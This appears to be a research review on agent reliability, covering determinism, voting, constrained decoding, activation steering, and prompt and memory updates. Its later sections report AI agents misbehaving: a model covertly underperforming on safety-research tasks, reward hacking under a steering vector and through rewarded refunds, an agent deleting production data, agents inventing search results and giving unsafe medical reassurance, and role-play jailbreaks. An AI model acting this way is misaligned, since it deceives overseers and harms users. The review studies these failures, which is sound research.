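Output can be repeatable at temperatures above 0 if the software draws tokens using a fixed seed (a starting value for the random number generator), which makes the draws the same on every run. Xin and colleagues replayed 512 maths answers exactly at temperature 1. An operator could therefore keep the random exploration that seemed to help DeepSWE-preview, though each rerun would repeat bad draws as well as good ones.

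### How an early difference spreads

Small differences in wording usually matter little when a model answers a question in one go. Xin and colleagues gave a Qwen3 model 1,319 maths problems at three levels of server load, using SGLang's standard settings. The text changed on 790 of the problems, but the final answer changed on only 33. Wording differences matter more for an agent, because a different phrase can lead to a different tool call. The call then returns a different result, which becomes part of the context for every later step.

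Bjarnason and colleagues give an example in which the task was to add a method to the Paginator class in the web framework Django. Two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 were identical for 93 tokens. Then one continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code". The first run assumed the file's location and searched only that file. The second searched the whole directory, which returned more of the surrounding code. The first run had the right file but inserted the method in the wrong place and broke the program, while the second succeeded.

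Several studies find that runs diverge early. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models ten times on each of 19 office tasks, with simulated tools that always returned the same output for the same input. When two runs diverged, they did so within the first two steps in 60% of cases. This is less surprising given that even the hard tasks took only three tool calls on average. Agents usually called the same tools in the same order but with different details, such as another search phrase, and this variation was unrelated to whether they succeeded.

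*Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) studied longer tasks of about 20 rounds of tool calls and concluded that failure builds up gradually. Lee compared successful and failed runs by the same model on the same task, checking how closely each run's tools matched those that most successful runs used. The two groups showed no clear difference during the first half of the run, but the difference became significant at the three-quarter mark. After an agent called an unusual tool, its next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be unusual too.

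Lee regards this as evidence against a single early mistake, but the measure covers only which tools an agent used. Both Django runs started with the same search program in the same command-line tool, so the measure would not have shown their early split. Runs could well split in their first few words and not differ in the tools they use until much later. Cause and effect are also unclear, since an agent already struggling may turn to unusual tools.

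### Repeated runs on OSWorld

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues provide the fullest comparison of the sources of variation. Their April 2026 study found the wide gap between pass@10 and pass^10 on OSWorld, using Agent S3 with GPT-5. To find the causes of such gaps, they changed one thing at a time and ran each task three times per setting.

Average scores can hide that some tasks improved while others got worse, so the researchers also compared each task with itself. McNemar's test counts the tasks that started succeeding in all three runs (b) and the tasks that stopped doing so (c). The statistic is (b − c)²/(b + c). With 50 gains and 30 losses, it is 400/80 = 5, above the usual significance threshold of 3.84. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test also counts partial changes, such as a task that goes from one success to two.

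Three smaller open models ran with temperature 0 and batch-invariant kernels. In another setting, the model first wrote a plan from the instruction and a screenshot, then had to follow it in every run. The table shows pass^3, the share of tasks that succeeded in all three runs.

| Model | Normal sampling | Deterministic | Deterministic, fixed plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 22.2% | 16.6% | 21.9% |
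| OpenCUA | 12.5% | 18.0% | 18.8% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 15.2% | 20.5% | 16.9% |

Deterministic decoding significantly helped OpenCUA and UI-TARS but significantly hurt Qwen. With the fixed plan, Qwen recovered most of its loss, but UI-TARS lost most of its gain.

Outcomes still varied between runs under deterministic decoding. If an agent got the same result on a task every time, its pass^3 would equal its average success rate. OpenCUA's success rate was 25.9%, but its pass^3 was 18.0%. This gap of 7.9 percentage points was smaller than the 10.1 points with normal sampling. Something outside the model must have differed between runs, perhaps a window that took longer to open or a web page that had changed.

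Nobody knows whether larger models would respond in the same way, because the researchers tested determinism only on these three. OpenAI's interface required temperature 1 for GPT-5, for instance. For three stronger models they left the sampling alone and changed other things:

| Setting | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 45.4% | 61.2% | 35.7% |
| Cosmetic changes between runs | 41.6% | 55.7%* | 35.5% |
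| Clarified instructions | 57.6%* | 67.3%* | 38.2%* |
| Retries after a bare failure message | 55.7%* | 66.8%* | 49.6%* |
| Retries with specific feedback | 63.2%* | 70.6%* | 63.4%* |
| Clarified, plan from earlier runs | 61.8%* | 63.2%* | 43.5%* |
| Clarified, refined plan | 65.1%* | 66.2% | 42.4% |

These figures are also pass^3. An asterisk marks a change that is significant on at least one of the two tests. The last two rows are compared with the clarified instructions, and the other rows with the original instructions.

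### Changes in the environment

An agent's context includes whatever its tools return, so a change in the environment can lead the agent to act differently. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) notes that this can happen even when decoding is deterministic. For example, a search engine may return its results in a different order, or a server may respond slowly.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues changed the wallpaper, cursor size, dock position, icons and time zone, none of which should affect the task. Claude's pass^3 fell by 5.5 percentage points, which was statistically significant. GPT-5's fell by 3.8 points, which could be chance, and Kimi's hardly changed, perhaps because its results already varied so much. The researchers class all five changes as cosmetic, but a new time zone changes the clock the agent sees and might matter in a task that involves dates.

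### Ambiguous instructions

Users often leave out details that seem obvious to them. One OSWorld instruction was "Make Times New Roman the default Font". GPT-5 changed the default for the open document, but the test required a change for all future documents. Another instruction asked for a "note" on a slide. Kimi added a comment, but the test checked for speaker notes. Both readings of each instruction are reasonable, and an agent that switches between them from run to run will sometimes fail.

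To measure the effect, the researchers gave GPT-5 the code that checks each task and had it add any requirements missing from the instruction. They then corrected 25 of the 361 rewritten instructions by hand, because 20 made the task impossible and five revealed the answer. In one of the 20, GPT-5 had changed a request to brighten an image into a request to darken it. The clarified instructions raised pass^3 by 12.2 percentage points for GPT-5, 6.1 for Claude and 2.5 for Kimi.

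This probably overstates how much clearer instructions would help in ordinary use, because the rewriting drew on the test's own success criteria, and few users could describe what they want so exactly. In one task, to add a researcher's details to a spreadsheet, the rewritten instruction supplied the address of the right web page, so the agent no longer had to search for it. Some of the gain also came from working around faulty tests. Another task asked for five addresses, but its checking code accepted only a list of three. When the rewritten instruction asked for three, the agent succeeded in all three runs, up from none.

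Feedback after a failed attempt helped even more. The agent could retry up to five times. In one version it was told only that it had failed, and in the other a language model playing the user explained in a few sentences what was wrong. With this explanation, all three models reached a pass^3 above 63%. For GPT-5 and Claude, a single attempt with clarified instructions did slightly better than up to six attempts with only a failure message. Kimi benefited much more from the extra attempts.

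Real users can't always provide such feedback. The simulated user had access to the test's criteria and knew for certain when the agent had failed. In one task, Claude was asked to turn off "Dim screen when inactive". It did, but failed because the test checked a different setting, which the simulated user then named. Retrying also isn't enough if the failed attempt did lasting damage, such as deleting a database. Resolving the ambiguity before acting may be safer, although an agent that asks about everything is a nuisance.

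Yagubyan also found that ambiguous requests make agents less consistent. The details in their tool calls, such as dates and search terms, overlapped by 0.52 on average for ambiguous requests and 0.72 for clear ones, where 1 means identical. But overlap varied slightly more between models, from 0.57 to 0.81, and only four of the 19 tasks were ambiguous, so the data don't really support Yagubyan's conclusion that operators gain more from clearer tasks than from changing the model.

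### Different plans

Even a clear task can allow several plans. On an expense reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench*, a test of agents on business software, one Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) attributes such differences to decisions like which application to open first, or whether to retry a failed step or move on.

The plans that Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues fixed in advance came from a model that had not yet tried the task. If such a plan is poor, the agent repeats it in every run, so the researchers also built plans from experience. After several runs with the clarified instructions, a model compared the successes with the failures. It then wrote a list of things to do and avoid, and a step-by-step plan for the next round. The researchers used another round of runs to refine the plan. If every run of a task had succeeded, the agent got no new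 advice.

GPT-5's pass^3 rose from 57.6% to 61.8% with the first plan and to 65.1% with the refined one. Kimi improved with the first plan, then slipped slightly with the refined one. Claude got significantly worse with the first plan and recovered most of the loss with the refined one. The researchers suspect Claude got worse because it often writes code instead of clicking through menus. The comparison relied on what changed on the screen, so it may have missed much of what Claude did and produced incomplete advice.

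The method needs a person or a reliable test to identify which runs succeeded. The agents also repeated the same tasks that the plans came from. Repeating tasks matches how a nightly job runs, but the results don't show whether a plan would help with a similar task the agent has never tried.

### Repeatable mistakes

An agent can behave consistently and still be wrong every time. In the expenses task, the model Doubao scored 0.10 in all three runs. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran four models ten times on each of 200 questions that required looking up several documents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most accurate and most consistent of the four, but 61% of its errors were on questions where it took nearly the same steps every time. For Llama 3.1 70B, the least consistent, it was 25%. These percentages may be somewhat too high, because the scoring marked some correct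 answers wrong over small differences in wording, such as "and" for "&".

Agents that act consistently are still more often correct. The four models answered 82% to 87% of questions correctly when their ten runs followed at most two different sequences of actions, and 41% to 65% when they followed four or more. Part of this difference arises because easy questions produce both consistent behaviour and correct answers. Failed runs also tend to differ from one another rather than repeat a single bad plan. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) measured how alike two runs of the same customer service task were, and pairs of successful runs scored 0.95 while pairs of failed runs scored 0.40.

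For operators, the OSWorld results suggest working on the instructions before trying to remove randomness. Clarification raised pass^3 for all three models that received it, while deterministic decoding helped two models and hurt one. However, no model received both treatments, so the comparison is indirect. The clarified instructions also drew on the test's own criteria, which gave them an advantage.

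Determinism is more useful for finding out what went wrong. If the PocketOS deletion had come from a fully deterministic agent, engineers could have recreated the situation in a sandbox, watched the agent make the same request again, and then changed one instruction or permission at a time to see which change prevented it. But the agent would have deleted the volume every time it met exactly those circumstances.

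## Can each step the model generates be made more dependable?

Small error rates add up over a long run, which researchers call compounding error. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and the steps are independent, its chance of getting 100 steps right is 0.99^100, or about 37%. At 99.9% per step, the chance is about 90%, so a small improvement per step could make a large difference to a whole run. Without retraining the model, an operator can request the same step several times and take a vote, restrict which tokens the model can output (constrained decoding), or alter the model's internal computation as it runs (activation steering).

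Real runs are often long enough for this to matter. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) examined 743,819 tool calls from Claude Code and Codex sessions. The median session had 22 tool results in Claude Code and 40 in Codex, and the longest 1% had more than 815 in Claude Code and 2,618 in Codex. Between 4% and 5% of the calls returned an error. If every error ended the run, only about 35% of 22-call sessions in Claude Code would finish. In practice an agent sees the error message and can try something else, so this calculation overstates the effect of mistakes that are visible and reversible. It is more realistic for mistakes that produce no error message, such as the PocketOS deletion, where the server did what the agent requested.

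### Voting on every step

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reports the most striking result for voting. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves (2^20 − 1), and a single wrong move counted as failure.

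The system makes a separate call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, for every move. The prompt contains the rules, a fixed strategy, the previous move and the current position, and the model returns the next move and the resulting position. The software discards any response that is badly formatted or reaches the 750-token limit. Responses longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time, compared with roughly 0.1% for shorter ones. The software keeps sampling until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. With k = 3, the system finished the puzzle without an error.

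A short calculation shows why a small lead is enough. Suppose each sample is right with probability p and otherwise gives one particular wrong answer. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead, and swap every right vote for a wrong one and vice versa. The swapped sequence ends with the wrong answer k ahead, and its probability is ((1 − p)/p)^k times that of the original. This holds for every such sequence, so the right answer wins with probability

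1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

With p = 0.99 and k = 3, the odds in favour of the right answer are 99^3 to 1, or 970,299 to 1. At those odds, the chance of completing a million steps without an error is only 36%. With k = 4, it is 99%. Raising k from 3 to 4 adds only about one sample per step, because each step needs about k/(2p − 1) samples on average, which is 3.1 for k = 3 and 4.1 for k = 4. The real run could use k = 3 because the model's error rate was much lower than 1%. For an error rate of one in 1,000, the same formula gives a 99.9% chance of success.

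The formula assumes that p is above one half and the same for every step, and that the samples are independent. It also assumes a single possible wrong answer, which is pessimistic because several wrong answers would split the wrong votes. Voting is pointless with fully deterministic inference, because the samples must be able to differ.

### Errors that samples share

Independence is the weakest of these assumptions. The samples come from the same model and prompt, so whatever causes an error in one may cause it in the others. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) describes how a majority of agents can converge on the same wrong answer for this reason and outvote the few that have it right.

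If a million-step task had one confusing step, on which the model is right only 40% of the time, that step would barely lower the model's average accuracy. But with k = 3, voting would pick the right answer on that step only 23% of the time, so the whole run would succeed at most 23% of the time. Raising k to 4 would lower that limit to 16%, because a higher k makes the more common answer more likely to win.

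Meyerson and colleagues found a milder case. At step 10,241, the prompt listed the disks on one peg from bottom to top, starting with 14 and ending with 2. Some samples mistook disk 14 for the top one and proposed an illegal move. The right answer won, but only after 18 votes. The wrong samples wrote the resulting position in two different ways, which split their votes and may have helped the right answer win. More generally, when the researchers allowed long responses and repaired badly formatted ones, the first two votes were both wrong on far more steps than independent errors would produce. Discarding long or badly formatted responses reduced these double errors.

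The puzzle also suits voting unusually well. Each move has one right answer, the prompt supplies the strategy, and the position contains everything else the model needs to know. An agent asked to fix a bug doesn't know how many steps it will need, and two equally good edits may not match word for word. A second model could judge whether two proposals are equivalent, but it would also make mistakes. Voting on larger chunks doesn't solve this, because long sequences of actions rarely match. By the paper's cost formula, at 99% accuracy per move, giving each call 1,000 moves instead of one would make the million-step task more than 10,000 times as expensive.

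Some business tasks divide neatly into steps. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) breaks the tax treatment of a cross-border sale into a fixed series of decisions, such as the type of product, the country and the rate, and each answer can be scored separately. Meyerson and colleagues also had models divide up a task themselves, voting on how to split it as well as on the answers. In a test that covered only arithmetic, their system solved every five-digit multiplication and about 95% of six-digit ones.

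Voting on the outcome of whole runs helps much less. In Mehta's question-answering experiment, taking the majority answer of three runs improved accuracy by only 0.1 to 2 percentage points, because many errors recurred across runs. Treating disagreement as a warning was more useful. When the agent answered only if all three runs agreed, three of the four models were right on 87% to 88% of the questions they answered, a gain of 6 to 14 points, but they answered only 54% to 62% of all questions. The fourth model, Gemini 3 Pro, gained about one point. Agreement between runs also predicted failure better than the agent's own confidence rating, which was close to useless.

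The agents in that experiment only looked things up. An agent that sends emails or cancels bookings can't do the whole job three times and compare the results, unless it works in a copy of the system or the software holds back its actions until the vote.

### Constrained decoding

A tool call must follow an exact format, usually JSON, a standard notation for labelled data. A missing bracket or an invented tool name makes the call fail. In *The Tool Decathlon* (2025), a benchmark of long tasks with many tools, most models succeeded less often when they made more tool-call errors, though this doesn't show that the errors caused the failures.

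Constrained decoding prevents formatting errors. Before drawing each token, the serving software sets the probability of every token that can't lead to a valid output to zero, then scales up the rest so that they add up to 1. Suppose a model is 70% likely to begin a question to the user, 20% likely to call a tool that runs tests and 10% likely to call one that edits a file. If the format allows only tool calls, the probabilities become 67% for the tests and 33% for the edit. The output will be a valid tool call unless it is cut off at a length limit, but without the constraint the model would probably have asked a question.

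Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Constrained Decoding* that format constraints are usually harmless in themselves, though many researchers have worried that they make models reason worse. If the constraint permits the right answer, it removes only wrong alternatives along the way, so the right answer's probability can't fall. The researchers tested open models on maths problems and letter puzzles. In one puzzle, the models had to join the last letters of several names. With the same prompt and reasoning text, the constraint raised the accuracy of six Qwen models by about three to six percentage points.

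Asking for a format in the prompt can lower a model's accuracy more than then enforcing it does. In *The Format Tax* (2026), models averaged 61.5% accuracy when they could answer freely and 57.3% when the prompt requested a particular format. Enforcing the format lowered accuracy further, to 55.7%, but raised the share of correctly formatted outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%. A good compromise is to let the model reason in ordinary text and enforce the format only for the final answer or tool call.

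For agents, however, a required format may exclude the best next step. In *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs*, Li, Zhang and Lv (2026) report that an agent in their company's production system stopped using its tools after someone switched on a JSON format for its final report. In controlled tests, all six open-weight models called tools in every run without the required format and in none with it. Neither instructing the models to use tools nor using the setting meant to force a tool call made a difference. Some models invented search results to fill in the report.

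The researchers traced the cause to the serving software. A Qwen model starts a tool call with "<", which can't begin valid JSON, so the software blocked it wherever a call could have started. Each setting worked correctly on its own. The fix was to let the agent use its tools freely, then make a separate call to the model to write the report in JSON. This restored tool use to 100% but required an extra model call and more tokens. Each condition had only five runs, but the mechanism explains the result well enough that the small sample matters little. GPT-5.4 mini, the only closed model in the test, did not have this problem.

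Restricting a model to a fixed set of answers can make it less likely to decline, even when declining is one of the options. *Repair, Not Improvement* (Janghoon Lee, 2026) tested three small Qwen models on requests with ten candidate tools, none of which was suitable for half of the requests. The constraint allowed only the ten tool names and "None". Compared with unconstrained one-line answers, it raised the smallest model's correct tool choices in English from 16.5% to 43.0% but cut its correct refusals from 59.0% to 35.5%. Compared with completely free answers, correct refusals fell by up to 29.5 percentage points and did not clearly improve for any model in either language tested. The constraint corrected 698 refusals that had been scored as wrong, but in 545 of those cases the original output had contained no readable answer. Lee concludes that the constraint repairs the output without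 improving the judgement behind it.

*Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) found a similar trade-off. Constrained decoding raised one model's tool selection from 49.5% to 78.1% on one benchmark, but on another it lowered a smaller model's reliability score from 83.6% to 60.9%, probably because the model named a tool when none was appropriate. These models have at most a few billion weights. Larger models make fewer formatting errors, so they may gain less from the constraint, but it is unclear whether they would also lose less. Operators want an agent to decline or ask when it is about to overstep, so any format should make both easy.

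### Activation steering

Each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token it processes. Some traits of the output correspond roughly to directions in the space of these numbers. Activation steering changes the activations along such a direction while the model runs.

Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 as a way to find directions in a model's activations for traits such as sycophancy, a tendency to flatter and agree. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training language models, explains the method, which starts from a plain description of the trait. The model generates responses that show the trait and others that don't, and the vector, v, is the difference between the average activations of the two groups. While the model runs, the software adds αv to its activations, which strengthens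 the trait if α is positive and suppresses it if α is negative.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, apply the same idea to the model's whole character. They had three open-weight models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and subtracted the average activations for these roles from those for the model's normal behaviour. The resulting direction, the Assistant Axis, measures how close the model is to its usual helpful character. Their method, activation capping, intervenes only when the model drifts too far from it:

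h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the list of activations, v is the axis (with length 1), ⟨h, v⟩ is the position of h along the axis, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 5, the formula leaves a position of 7 unchanged and raises a position of 3 to 5 by adding 2v to h.

The researchers tested capping on two of the models with 1,100 prompts that use role-play to obtain harmful answers. Harmful responses fell by nearly 60%, and the models' scores did not fall on four tests of maths, knowledge, instruction following and emotional intelligence. Such prompts worked on the unmodified models 65% to 89% of the time, so perhaps a quarter to a third would still succeed with capping. The researchers chose the threshold and the layers using results from these same tests, so new prompts might produce a smaller improvement.

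Most of the evidence for steering comes from conversations like these, in which the model takes no actions. Lu and colleagues observed the strongest drift when users were in emotional distress or pressed the model about its own consciousness. In conversations about coding, the models stayed close to their normal character. An overeager coding agent may be in that character when it deletes something, and capping would then do little to prevent the deletion.

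*RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026), one of the few direct tests on tool use, compares several steering methods with adding an instruction to the prompt. In single-turn tasks, the agent had to decide whether to call a tool, ask for missing information or decline. In multi-turn tasks, it had to complete a longer conversation with working tools.

| Model | Task | No intervention | Instruction in prompt | Best steering method |
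|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Single-turn decision | 32.0% | 40.5% | 42.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Multi-turn | 8.3% | 9.5% | 10.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Single-turn decision | 25.7% | 41.0% | 29.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Multi-turn | 3.0% | 4.7% | 7.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Single-turn decision | 38.7% | 65.7% | 46.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Multi-turn | 0.5% | 1.0% | 1.2% |

Steering beat the instruction on all three multi-turn tests, but only slightly. Its lead with Qwen was six of 600 conversations, and choosing the best of several steering methods after seeing the results overstates its advantage. On single-turn decisions, the instruction was much better for two of the three models. Steering can also harm performance on other tasks. One method shortened Llama's reasoning on maths problems by 23% but cut its accuracy from 50.6% to 33.8%. An instruction to be brief shortened the reasoning more and lowered accuracy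 by only 3.4 points.

These small models fail most of the multi-turn tasks anyway. Anthropic has steered stronger models, from its Claude family, with vectors for emotions, and *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) discusses the results. In Claude Mythos Preview, vectors for positive emotions made destructive actions more common, while those for negative emotions made the model more likely to pause and reason. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, however, a vector for desperation increased reward hacking, the exploiting of flaws in how a model's work is scored, even though the output showed no sign of desperation.

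Anthropic's results show that steering can change what an agent does, but the effects are hard to predict from a vector's name. Peiris suggests that the vectors may track the model's situation, such as having run out of legitimate options, and only partly overlap with emotions. If so, steering an agent toward calm might change its tone without preventing the risky action. An operator would have to test each vector's effect on the actions that matter, including some it was never meant to change.

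### Guarantees, access and cost

| Technique | Guarantee | Access needed | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting on steps | None for a single step; few errors overall if the right answer is the most common and errors are independent | Any model that gives varied samples | Usually three or more calls per step; work to divide the task |
| Constrained decoding | Output in the required format, if generation finishes | Own server, or a provider that offers it | Little computing time; may suppress questions, refusals or tool calls |
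| Activation steering | None | The model's internal activations | Little computing time; experiments to find a direction and check for side effects |

None of these techniques checks whether the user wants the action. The request that deleted PocketOS's data was well formed, and a vote would have approved it if most samples had proposed it.

Constrained decoding is a sensible default for tool calls, as long as the agent can still ask a question or decline. Voting is worth the extra model calls when a step has one right answer and a mistake is expensive, as with the tax rate on a large invoice. Most operators who rent a model can't use steering. Based on results so far, they have little reason to switch to an open-weight model to get it, because a sentence in the prompt often works as well or better.

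## What happens when an agent's instructions and memory are updated during operation?

Adding a sentence to an agent's prompt can change what the agent does, and a language model can work out which sentence to add from the record of earlier runs. After the agent attempts a task, a model reviews the trajectory and the result, and the scaffold writes a lesson into the agent's instructions or memory. Later runs begin with that lesson in their context. For example, if an agent failed to cancel a booking because it searched by the customer's name, the lesson might be to look up the booking reference first.

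An agent can also read an error message and try again, but it keeps nothing from that once the run ends. A stored lesson carries over to other tasks, so it may help in hundreds of later runs or cause the same mistake in all of them.

### Rewriting prompts with GEPA

*GEPA* (Genetic-Pareto; Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) improves an agent's prompts by trial and selection. It starts with a simple prompt, a set of tasks and a program that scores the results. The system runs the prompt on a small batch of tasks, then gives a language model the prompt, the record of the runs, the scores and any error messages. The model looks for what went wrong and writes a new prompt. If the new prompt scores higher than the old one on the same batch, GEPA adds it to a pool, records which prompt it came from and scores it on a separate set of validation tasks. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt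 with the highest average score on the validation tasks.

GEPA rewrote the prompts of a system that answers questions by searching twice. The original prompt for the second search only told the model to write a query based on the question and a summary of the first search's results. GEPA's version tells the model to look for what is still missing. For instance, if the summary gives the population of a parish and the question is about the whole region, the query should name the region. With GPT-4.1 Mini, the system's accuracy rose from 38% to 69%.

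An optimizer that always revises the highest-scoring prompt tends to get stuck, so GEPA keeps a varied set. A prompt qualifies if it is the best, or tied for best, on at least one validation task. Suppose prompt A solves tasks 1, 2 and 3, prompt B solves only task 4, and prompt C solves tasks 1 and 2. C ties with A on two tasks, but GEPA drops it because A solves both of those and a third. GEPA then picks the next prompt to revise at random, weighted by the number of tasks on which each is best, so A has a 75% chance and B a 25% chance. B solves fewer tasks, but it may contain a lesson that A lacks. On four benchmarks with the small model Qwen3 8B, this rule raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always revising the best prompt.

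Across six benchmarks, ranging from maths to privacy, GEPA raised the average score from 45.2% to 54.9% with Qwen3 8B and from 53.0% to 65.2% with GPT-4.1 Mini. Reinforcement learning, which retrains the model's weights, raised Qwen's average to 48.9% using 24,000 runs per benchmark, while GEPA used between 1,839 and 7,051. Retraining did better on one maths benchmark, scoring 38% to GEPA's 32%. None of the six benchmarks measures whether an agent takes unintended actions when it can change files or accounts, so these gains are evidence about task success only.

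### Adding lessons one at a time

Asking a model to rewrite all of an agent's notes can erase most of what the agent has learned. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes this happening to an earlier method on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps such as email. The agent's notes had grown to 18,282 tokens, and its accuracy was 66.7%. At the next update, the model condensed the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved with no notes.

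Their own method, ACE, stores each lesson as a separate entry with an identifier and counts of how often it has helped and how often it has done harm. During a task, the agent marks which entries were useful or misleading. One model call extracts lessons from the run, and another turns them into a few new or revised entries. Ordinary code merges these into the list and removes near-duplicates. No step requires a model to reproduce the whole list, so an entry can't be lost just because a model shortened the list too much.

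The table shows average scores on AppWorld with the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3.1.

| Method | When it learned | Given correct answers while learning | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lessons | – | – | 42.4% |
| GEPA | Before the test | Yes | 46.4% |
| ACE | Before the test | Yes | 59.4% |
| ACE | Before the test | No | 57.2% |
| ACE | During the test | No | 56.1% |
| ACE | Before and during the test | No | 59.5% |

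ACE also made the agent more consistent across related tasks. AppWorld groups its tasks into scenarios and counts a scenario as solved only if the agent completes every task in it. On the standard set, the share of scenarios solved rose from 42.9% to 64.3% when ACE had learned beforehand with access to the correct answers.

ACE needed 357 runs and about 2.6 hours to learn before the test, while GEPA needed 1,434 runs and 15 hours. ACE's long list of lessons makes every later request longer, but a provider can reuse text it has already processed. In a test with GPT-5.1, the provider reused 92% of the input tokens, which cut the cost of input by 83%. GEPA gained only four points, a weaker result than its own developers reported, but the developers of a rival method ran this comparison.

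ACE depends on feedback about whether the agent succeeded. In AppWorld, the agent writes code, and a failed command produces an error. In FiNER, a financial benchmark, the model labels items in company reports with one of 139 types, and a wrong label produces no error. When ACE learned during the FiNER test without the correct answers, accuracy fell from 70.7% to 67.3%. On a second financial benchmark, which involves calculations, accuracy rose from 67.5% to 78.5% under the same conditions.

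### Learning live or between deployments

GEPA mainly works between deployments. An operator runs it on a set of practice tasks, then deploys the resulting prompt and leaves it unchanged. ACE can work that way too, or it can update the list after every live task.

On AppWorld, the agent that kept learning while it ran and the agent with a frozen list had almost the same average score (59.5% and 59.4%). The frozen-list agent completed more tasks on the standard set (76.2% against 69.6%), but the live-learning agent completed more on the harder set (66.0% against 57.3%). Live learning may therefore be more useful when the work differs from the practice tasks. However, only the frozen list had the benefit of correct answers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of live updating.

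*Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (January 2026), a successor to ACE, revises both the lessons and the procedure for learning them, which ACE leaves fixed. It learns from practice runs, and it reached higher accuracy on them than ACE with 4.8 times fewer runs and in about a fourteenth of the time. The resulting contexts ranged from 1,500 to 86,000 tokens, depending on the task. An operator who adopts it gives up some control, because the rules for what the agent may learn also change.

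### What added instructions can fix

An extra instruction can greatly reduce some faults without eliminating them. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, hid malicious code in copies of public software projects and asked agents to turn the projects into tools. The best of six models refused only 7.3% of them. When instructed to judge each project's safety first and refuse unsafe ones, the same model refused 69.0%.

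Harmful actions may be harder to prevent by changing what a model is told. In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute found that telling a model its target was real did not lower its rate of harmful actions.

But an instruction can also make behaviour worse. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes OpenAI researchers who gave the model matched coding tasks, described either as safety research or as work on making models more capable. The model met about 10% of the hidden scoring criteria when the tasks were described as safety research and 16% when they were described as capability work. Adding instructions to be careful widened the gap by half. Marcus Williams, one of the researchers, suggests the model treats safety research tasks as dubious but doesn't openly refuse them. If so, telling it to be careful would make it more likely to hold back.

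Instructions can also become outdated when the model changes. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*, OpenAI advises developers switching to the new model to reconsider phrases such as "be concise", because it is already briefer than its predecessors. Instructions about a task seem to transfer between models better than those about style. Prompts that GEPA developed with Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts developed on GPT-4.1 Mini itself.

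### How harmless memories can cause harm

In another experiment, Shao and colleagues had a coding agent fix ordinary software bugs for three rounds and summarise the strategies that worked. They then asked it to write harmful code. The agent refused 99.4% of these requests without the strategies in its context and 54.4% with them, while the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The experiment compares the strategies only with having no memory, so it doesn't show whether particular lessons caused the change or whether any long passage of coding advice would have had a similar effect.

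The same team wrote 40 short histories for agents in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each contained past actions and the feedback they received, followed by a new request. In more than 60% of cases, leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, repeated what had earned good feedback even where it hurt the user or the business. One medical agent reassured a user who had been shot and suggested deep breathing. Without the histories, none of the models did anything unsafe. The researchers designed the cases to provoke this behavior, so the 60% figure doesn't show how often it happens in ordinary use.

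In a longer simulation, a customer service agent handled 100 rounds of requests, and the team tested it on the same ten queries every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. The team found in the logs that the agent had recently granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating for it. The agent then began to treat refunds as a way to get high ratings, which is a form of in-context reward hacking. This was a single simulation with ten test queries, but it shows that one highly rated mistake can do more damage than fifty rounds of gradual change.

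A change in an agent's behavior can be wrongly attributed to its memory. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran an email agent through 1,867 messages from one mailbox at Enron, the American energy company, from the period before its collapse. Violations such as leaks of private information accumulated over time, but this also happened with an agent that had no memory, because the emails themselves had become more sensitive.

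To isolate the effect of memory, the researchers saved a copy of the agent's memory after every 200 interactions and tested each copy on the same 40 requests. The agent could read the copy but not add to it. They attributed a violation to memory only if the agent handled the same request safely without memory and they could trace the harmful content to something stored.

Violations rose as memory grew, although nobody had planted anything in it. In two simulated offices, memory designs that search widely through old material reached violation rates of 30% to 50%, while one that keeps only recent material mostly stayed between 10% and 20%. The tests used requests that had already caused trouble in a pilot, but randomly chosen requests showed the same trend at lower rates. Violations still rose with memory when the interactions were shuffled, so the amount of stored material seems to matter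 more than its order.

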